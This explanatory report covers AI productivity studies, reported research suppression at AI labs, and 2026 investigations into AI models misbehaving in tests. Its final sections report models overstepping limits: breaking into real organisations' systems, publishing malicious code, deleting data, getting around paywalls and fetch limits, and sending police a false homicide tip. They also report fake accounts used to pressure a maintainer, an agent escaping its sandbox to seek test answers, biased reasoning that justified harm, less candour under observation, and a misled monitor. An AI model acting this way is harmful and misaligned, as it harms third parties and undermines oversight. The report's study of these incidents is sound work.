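Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers didn't want to work without AI and refused to take part. The trial therefore probably lost many of the people whom AI helped most, which suggests that the true gain was larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The correct figure for late 2025 could well lie between METR's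 estimate and Anthropic's.

### METR's own survey

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person delivers with it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

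METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about speed and count tasks they would never have done by hand. It gives the example of someone who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and works at the usual pace for the rest. This person seems to work almost four times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9), even if the website is worth very little. Anthropic's average reported gain of 50% is too low for most of its engineers to have counted tasks as extreme as this one. But they could have made a milder version of the same error, because they would not otherwise have done 27% of their assisted work.

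METR's respondents, who worked elsewhere, put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Anthropic's figure for August 2025, 1.5 times, falls between the two. If loyalty to Anthropic were the main cause of its high estimate, METR's respondents should have reported much smaller gains. Ordinary optimism about AI could therefore produce a figure like Anthropic's without any pressure from an employer. The 1.3 is also close to what the developers in METR's first trial had felt at the time, which suggests that people's memories of how useful AI was don't change much in a year.

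METR's sample was not neutral, though. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The researchers also examined the seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the measures of value. They found public results of the work for only two of them, and were confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have known from the first trial how easily people overestimate their gains, and either corrected for it or overcorrected. Anthropic's engineers work with colleagues who share the goal of making Claude succeed, which probably raises their own estimates.

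People who like a tool don't always say it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on 2,898 engineers who answered questions about GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. Although 86% were satisfied with it, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. People can probably estimate the hours they saved in a recent week more accurately than a percentage gain in productivity.

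METR has since looked for a way to run trials when few developers will work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot METR published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models for the same task, making a piece of software run faster. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI, but it does show that a survey of engineers who used the models of August 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

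### Later studies of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has kept polling its employees and reports the results mostly in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. According to METR, the surveys in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the card for Claude Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), one question was whether Opus 4.5 could completely replace a junior machine learning researcher.

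A much larger study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), followed in October 2026 and relied less on staff's memories. According to a Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the study drew on employment records, calendars, logs of AI use, measures of output and hiring scorecards, as well as staff surveys and 17 interviews.

Hiring records support part of what the engineers had feared in 2025. Junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. The company was not cutting jobs overall, since it tripled in size over the past year. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI, but the hiring records can't confirm that explanation.

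The output figures had also become much larger. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that engineers submitted 5.1 times as many code changes each as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted AI agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply afterwards. They acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Some might have adopted them because they were starting a big coding project, and would have written more code anyway. In one check on quality, they found that colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people.

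Using company records avoids relying on people's memories, but it doesn't remove doubts about the company's motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that Anthropic published the study when it was expected to list its shares as soon as November, and that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its motives and framing. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and criticizes the paper for treating human attention as the bottleneck without discussing whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

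That autumn, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It measures model progress rather than an average engineer's output, so it can't confirm or refute the 50% figure from 2025.

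Anthropic could delete any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so METR was not working as an independent outsider. METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, and it lists the important items they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers' work.

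In August, Anthropic published its own assessment of the risks of AI automating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

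## Research reported as delayed or withheld at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, have reportedly delayed or withheld research. Readers get no notice of this, whereas METR was able to tell its readers that Anthropic had removed evidence. The public knows about the research from departing employees, leaked internal messages and people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Press accounts describe the missing papers only in general terms.

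### Brundage on OpenAI's publication review

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, during which he was head of policy research and then senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence. He explained his decision in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, writing that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought companies could reasonably set some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him the constraints "have become too much".

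Brundage's account is the best evidence that OpenAI's pre-publication review was restrictive by 2024. He gave it under his own name, he knew the rules because he had drafted some of them, and he wasn't trying to hurt the company, since he encouraged others to work there. But he didn't name any paper that reviewers had stopped or changed, and he complained about restrictions on topics in general, not on unfavourable findings.

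Constraints on publishing were also only one of his reasons for leaving. He had too little time for research, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* mentions only the constraints, which makes his departure look more like a protest than it was.

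OpenAI broke up his team when he left. The team's economists moved to a group under Ronnie (Aaron) Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy. Wired had four unnamed sources, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. The sources said that at least two members of the economic research team had quit in frustration.

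One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Other outlets repeated the claim in stronger terms. Landymore paraphrased it as saying that the team was turning into a "propaganda arm", a much harsher charge than the one in Cunningham's quoted words.

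Cunningham was in a good position to know, since his CV lists about a year in OpenAI's data science group before he joined the economists in 2024. He later moved to METR, whose staff page, *Tom Cunningham*, credits him with co-writing research on how people use ChatGPT but gives no reason for the move. His message is good evidence of how he saw the team, because he wrote it for colleagues and had little reason to exaggerate for the press. But outsiders have only a few words of it and can't tell whether he went on to describe a particular study.

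Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal Slack message soon afterwards. Kwon wrote that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He said OpenAI was "not just a research institution" because it also puts AI into the world and is therefore expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. He added that he didn't mean the company should avoid talking about these subjects.

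The message could mean that researchers may publish a worrying result and the company should then act on it, or that the result should wait until the company has a remedy to announce with it. The second reading could delay research on jobs for years, because economists could measure job losses long before anyone knew how to prevent them. Wired saw the message itself, so this evidence is stronger than an anonymous recollection of what Kwon said. The message shows what an executive told staff to aim for, but not that anyone stopped a paper.

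OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered possible disruptions as well as benefits. This does not fully address the allegation, because a team can publish more papers every year and still withhold the ones that make its employer look bad.

Anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had grown more cautious about work on job displacement and preferred to publicise good news, eWeek reports. An economist who had worked with the company said it increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. Wired presumably knew who the sources were and could judge whether they had seen what they described, but readers can't judge that or tell whether the sources reached their view independently.

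### What OpenAI's economists have published

OpenAI's publication record is the only part of this dispute that anyone can examine. Its early work on jobs gave cause for concern. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues, a team that included OpenAI researchers, estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. According to a summary of the paper by Brookings, a Washington think tank, about 19% of workers might see more than half of their tasks affected.

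The two 2025 publications that journalists discussed were more positive than the 2023 paper. A September report on how people use ChatGPT presented that use as a source of economic value, and a later one found that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. This difference fits the change that Wired's sources described, but the comparison covers only three publications, and critics had chosen the two from 2025 as examples of what concerned them.

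OpenAI published a less comfortable study four months after Wired's report. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) sorted 921 American occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job still needs a person, and whether lower prices would bring in enough new customers to keep workers employed. Richmond used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to assess the last two criteria. The customer assessment was based on the model's estimate of how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%.

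| Category | How a job gets there | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | AI can do much of it, there is little need for a person, and demand may not grow enough | 18% |
| Will reorganise | AI can do much of it and a person is still needed, but demand won't grow enough to keep everyone employed | 24% |
| Grows with AI | AI can do much of it, and lower prices may raise demand enough | 12% |
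| Less immediate change | No clear pressure in the short term | 46% |

The top two rows add up to 42% of jobs, or more than 60 million, in which employment may fall. A company determined to hide AI's effect on jobs probably wouldn't have published that. Richmond cautions that the categories are not forecasts of job losses and calls the estimates of demand rough. It's still odd to use a company's product to estimate how many workers the product will displace. Where Richmond compares the model's answers with outside research, they don't seem biased in AI's favor. The model estimated that demand for teachers would respond only about half as much to prices as a study in Wisconsin had found, and a weaker response means fewer new customers and less protection for jobs.

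The study's framing was milder than its figures. In his introduction, Chatterji warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects. A MarketWatch article on Morningstar's site presented the study as a challenge to gloomier forecasts, with "just 18%" of jobs at higher risk. MarketWatch also wrongly reported that reorganisation or expansion was more likely than job losses among that 18%, when the study's framework counts reorganising and growing jobs separately.

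Outside economists had already found signs of actual harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other work, while employment of more experienced workers held steady.

Richmond's team worked with records of ChatGPT use and did not know any user's occupation, so those records couldn't show who had lost a job. The outside researchers had better data for this question. OpenAI published no similar finding, but a gap in a company's publications is weak evidence of suppression unless there is some reason to think that the company did the study.

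OpenAI's later reports mostly describe how work is changing. *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* applied the jobs framework to the European Union in June 2026. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* followed in September and covered people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. In November, *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, highlighted shifting demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Brookings describes an earlier outside study that looked for losses and found that freelancers in exposed occupations got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after new AI tools came out in 2022. Both results can be true, because clients may spend more on AI projects while hiring fewer people for the work that AI now does.

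Some of OpenAI's own material supports Cunningham's description of a team with two jobs. OpenAI's website lists the American and European jobs frameworks and the September report under "Global Affairs", not "Research". *Senior Economist*, OpenAI's advertisement for a post on the team, describes its purpose as producing rigorous insights and helping shape "the global conversation around AI and economic growth". Together, these facts make it believable that an economist there would feel a conflict between the two jobs, but neither shows that anyone altered a result.

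OpenAI has also given outsiders more access to its data and tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced downloadable data on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to propose projects using its tools and data, and it had named 14 individuals and teams by August. In the invitation, OpenAI promises "credible, independent evidence" but also mentions "review processes", without saying whether it can refuse publication. If it can, these economists are in much the same position as Scheuerman was with the study he never got permission to publish.

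The record as a whole is more consistent with a preference for favourable subjects and framing than with a ban on bad news, but it is not enough to establish what happened in 2025. OpenAI published its least flattering recent figures after the press had accused it of hiding such findings, and the accusations may have made it more willing to approve them.

### Slower publication at Google DeepMind

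The complaints at DeepMind cover technical research too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder to publish studies of its AI work by introducing tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former research scientists, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. DeepMind now held certain papers back for six months and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

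Google's 2020 "sensitive topics" review singled out subjects that might cause trouble, while the 2025 rules were mainly meant to protect its competitive position. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that rivals could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays two examples of research the lab held back, one showing weaker performance by Google's own models and another on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

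DeepMind told the Financial Times that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. There is little doubt that the rules changed, since the company acknowledged updating them and seven scientists described stricter ones. The evidence about individual papers is weaker because the accounts include no titles, authors or dates. Outsiders can't check whether those papers were finished, were any good, or came out later.

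The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that DeepMind's rules would slow progress in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). By January 2026, AI companies in general were keeping private the kind of research they might once have shared, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

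The rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a company that tracks where technical workers go, showing that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had weakened one of the lab's main attractions. This is speculation based on timing, and it isn't particularly well supported by where people went. A quarter of those who left in the past year joined Anthropic, which also withholds research that could help its competitors. They may have moved for the money, the colleagues or the models.

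### Commercial secrecy or suppression

A company might withhold research to protect a trade secret, such as a better way to train a model, or to suppress an unfavourable finding, such as a test showing that the model gives dangerous answers. Most people would accept the first reason from a business and object to the second, but a company has both reasons to withhold many papers.

If DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini does worse than a rival's model at some task, publishing the result would embarrass Google. It would also give customers a reason to choose the rival's model and show the rival where Google is weak. A manager could refuse permission to publish for purely commercial reasons, and the public would be unable to tell this from a refusal meant to avoid embarrassment.

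The reported six-month embargo works the same way. It stops competitors from copying a new method while the method is still valuable. If the company applies it to a study of a model's faults, a newer model may have replaced the one studied by the time the study comes out. The company can then reply that the results are out of date, even if nobody designed the embargo for that purpose.

Publishing the research on OpenAI's weaknesses would presumably have made Google look better, so a wish to protect its image does not obviously explain why the research was held back. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or to keep the findings for its own use. Managers seem to have been cautious about comparisons with competitors in general, not only those that Google lost.

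Research on AI's wider effects on jobs should be easier to separate from trade secrets, because a finding about unemployment doesn't help anyone build a better model. If the allegations against OpenAI are true, this makes them more troubling than most of those against DeepMind. But such a study could draw on confidential records of how customers use ChatGPT, which would give the company a legitimate reason to review it.

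Outsiders could judge Google's motives better in 2020 because reporters learned what wording reviewers had asked authors to change. For the papers reported as withheld in 2025, the public has no draft to compare with a published version. Internal review records could provide evidence of motive if they showed that favourable papers were approved faster than unfavourable ones of similar commercial value, but only the companies have those records.

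### Google moves its responsibility team

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move a team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and staff discussions on a message board. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studies how talking to chatbots affects people, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

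The move was part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google. It came a few weeks after Demis Hassabis handed over daily management of the lab. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company had to "accelerate all this work".

Members of DeepMind's AI responsibility team told managers that moving the team would leave them less independent and less able to see what the Gemini developers were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Some asked to join research groups instead.

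Google's own earlier reasoning helps explain their worry about access. In 2024, the company said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The people worried about access may not have been on those teams, but the reasoning applies equally to anyone who tests models. Staff who learn about a new model late have less time to test it, and those who can't see how developers trained it may not know what to look for.

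Independence is harder to judge because DeepMind was never independent of Google's interests. Responsibility for safety and policy already overlapped there. Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, a biography of a DeepMind vice-president for global affairs, lists legal work, public policy and frontier AI safety among the areas he oversees. Even before the move, the 90 people could have had a manager with a stake in lobbying.

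Still, the new arrangement gives them more reason for caution. A study that finds chatbots harm some users' mental health could support regulation that the division's lobbyists oppose. OpenAI's economists work under a similar arrangement, since Chatterji reports to the executive in charge of global affairs. If researchers chose safer subjects on their own, a manager in that position wouldn't have to forbid anything, and there would be no withheld paper to leak.

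The Journal saw the email announcing the plan to move the team, which is good evidence for the plan. The only evidence for its effects is predictions by people who opposed it. They know the work better than any outsider, but they made those predictions before they had worked in the new division.

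## AI companies investigate their own models' misconduct, 2026

AI companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. In September and October, Anthropic published longer reports on its models' misconduct. These reports are incident investigations, based on records that usually only the company holds.

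### How Anthropic found the break-ins

On 30 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three happened during cybersecurity tests run with Irregular, an outside firm. In these tests, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. The company attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

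Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach one. If Anthropic hadn't investigated, the public would probably never have heard of these cases.

In August, while assembling transcripts (the full records of what a model wrote and did) to share with the non-profit METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the first search had missed, although the models in it had also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which explained that the company had relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

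The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

No outsider could have run a search on that scale. Finding the four known incidents again is a reasonable check on the method, but four cases are very few. Claude also did the second round of reading, and the September report itself describes how a model's written reasoning misled an automated monitor. The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing records for METR, an outside organization, so METR had contributed to the investigation before it read anything.

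### What the researchers concluded about Claude

The four incidents consisted of seven test runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The researchers examined three incidents closely and made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, an internal research model decided after long deliberation that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It attacked unrelated organisations and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Mythos 5 worried the researchers most. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

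In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September. The researchers wrote that they should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The researchers had changed their minds after a series of experiments. In the most persuasive one, they showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of these items came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently once it was pursuing a plan.

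The researchers also reran the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing its input. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without the extra evidence. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

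Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by continuing the task even when this could do harm.

The most creditable part of the report is its follow-up on the research model that stopped. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from that point rather than simply presenting its restraint as evidence of good judgement. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. When the researchers told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of learning that its original target had gone offline. The test therefore seems partly to blame, because it offered no way out.

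The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave the cause as a false message about internet access that the model had believed. That is close to the July explanation, which the report the article summarised had retracted.

### How far outsiders can check the September report

Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read it and dispute the company's interpretation. Repeating the experiments is much harder because outsiders don't have the internal research model and can't examine the internal activity of any of these models. The researchers also used that activity as evidence, but they treat it as inconclusive. They also say they relied heavily on AI systems to classify the models' answers and couldn't check every classification by hand.

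Anthropic's reassuring conclusions are the hardest to check. The company writes that the incidents reveal no new kind of misalignment, that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Because Anthropic sells Claude, it has a strong commercial interest in the last conclusion, which depends on far more records than the one transcript it released.

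In one of the report's tests, researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, and it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the test's operators wouldn't read. The researchers call the effect small, but think it suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. Such behaviour is not fully candid, though it is different from destroying evidence.

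### What Anthropic said about its own testing

Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but has since added one. It also said the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

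In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The researchers therefore don't know how well the result would carry over to the real world. They found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, although they think changes in training have reduced it.

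Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three main incidents. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described wider monitoring and better-protected test environments. The company also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic promised to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The company also said it would set up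 a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when.

### The October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. It covers milder misconduct, some of which happened while employees were using Claude for their own work. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories:

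- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It evaded limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considered the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and judged they had "minimal real-world impact".

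Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named. These are good reasons, but the omissions leave readers with little more than the company's own judgement of how serious the cases were. Anthropic also calls the cases examples and refers to those it has identified "to date", so the report may not be a complete count.

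The October cases suggest that a model may disregard a limit even when nobody has asked it to hack anything. This qualifies the September report's reassurance about ordinary use but doesn't refute it, because getting around a paywall is much less serious than attacking a company.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent some further incidents, but it also makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers use Claude.

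### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the day the report came out, the Philadelphia Police Department identified itself as one of the unnamed organisations and announced that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip through its website for unsolved murders. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A filter discarded the message as spam before it reached detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported.

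Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic AI on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later, according to Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) describes a later meeting between police officials and Anthropic representatives.

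Fewer than 20 days of the 81-day delay can have fallen between the discovery and the call to the police, so Anthropic did not know what had happened for most of that time. This is a different failing from concealment, but the result for the police was much the same. If the message had got past the filter, detectives could have spent weeks on a lead that nobody could correct.

If Anthropic discovered the tip after 18 September, it didn't know about it on 9 September, when it reported that the 481 million transcripts it had searched contained no further incidents as severe as the four. That statement can still be true, since a discarded tip is far less serious than a break-in. But the search either didn't include this run or didn't bring it to anyone's attention. The value of a company's statement that it found nothing else depends on what it searched and how severe an incident had to be to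 count.

### What government testers found

On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw data leaving a test system unexpectedly. AISI reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise and found that in 10 of them a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI published an incident report on 4 August.

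In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. It acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the incident, so it was investigating itself as well as Anthropic's model.

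The September report mentions this incident but defers it to a later assessment. Its summary that Claude concealed nothing and did not stray from the assigned task therefore applied only to the four incidents Anthropic had found, not to everything publicly known about Mythos 5 by then. Anthropic was open about this limit, but anyone who read only that report would have missed behaviour that the company itself later called "a severe form of dishonesty".

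Anthropic published the promised assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. On the same day, UK AISI published its own investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), in which it describes the two analyses as independent.

AISI's researchers recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This strongly supports Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning, because it comes from a different organisation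 studying a different incident. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

The two organisations disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. The disagreement matters to customers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may not behave well for them. If Anthropic had been the only investigator, the public might have heard only one of these explanations.

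### How OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed their incidents

OpenAI was the first of the companies to disclose such an incident. It announced in July that an agent had escaped its test environment and, over five days, broken into several outside computers to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agent was apparently looking for the answers to its test. OpenAI named the company its agent had attacked, but Anthropic's September report does not name the victims it describes.

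Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | An agent broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 runs |
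| 4 August | UK AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| August | Meta, confirming a case reported in the press | A model entered another company's systems |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, and a retraction of its first explanation |
| September | Google, confirming cases reported in the press | Gemini entered three companies' systems |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | Milder misconduct, including the false tip |
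| 23 October | Anthropic and UK AISI | Separate investigations of AISI's incident |

A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the results will report more incidents than one that searches or publishes less, so it would be unfair to conclude from the number of incidents Anthropic reported that its models behave worst. AISI's figures are better for comparing models because AISI gave several of them the same exercise. Mythos 5 came out far worse than the rest, though only one exercise was involved.

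The order of events suggests that one company's disclosure puts pressure on others to disclose. Anthropic reported its first incidents about a week after OpenAI did, and once two leading companies had admitted to break-ins, a third risked less by admitting to its own. These disclosures don't show how many cases the companies found and kept private, apart from any the law requires them to report.

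### Whether outside evaluators solve the problem

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered outside evaluators access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Under these plans some evaluators would be embedded, working inside the companies alongside staff. Outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for such work, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

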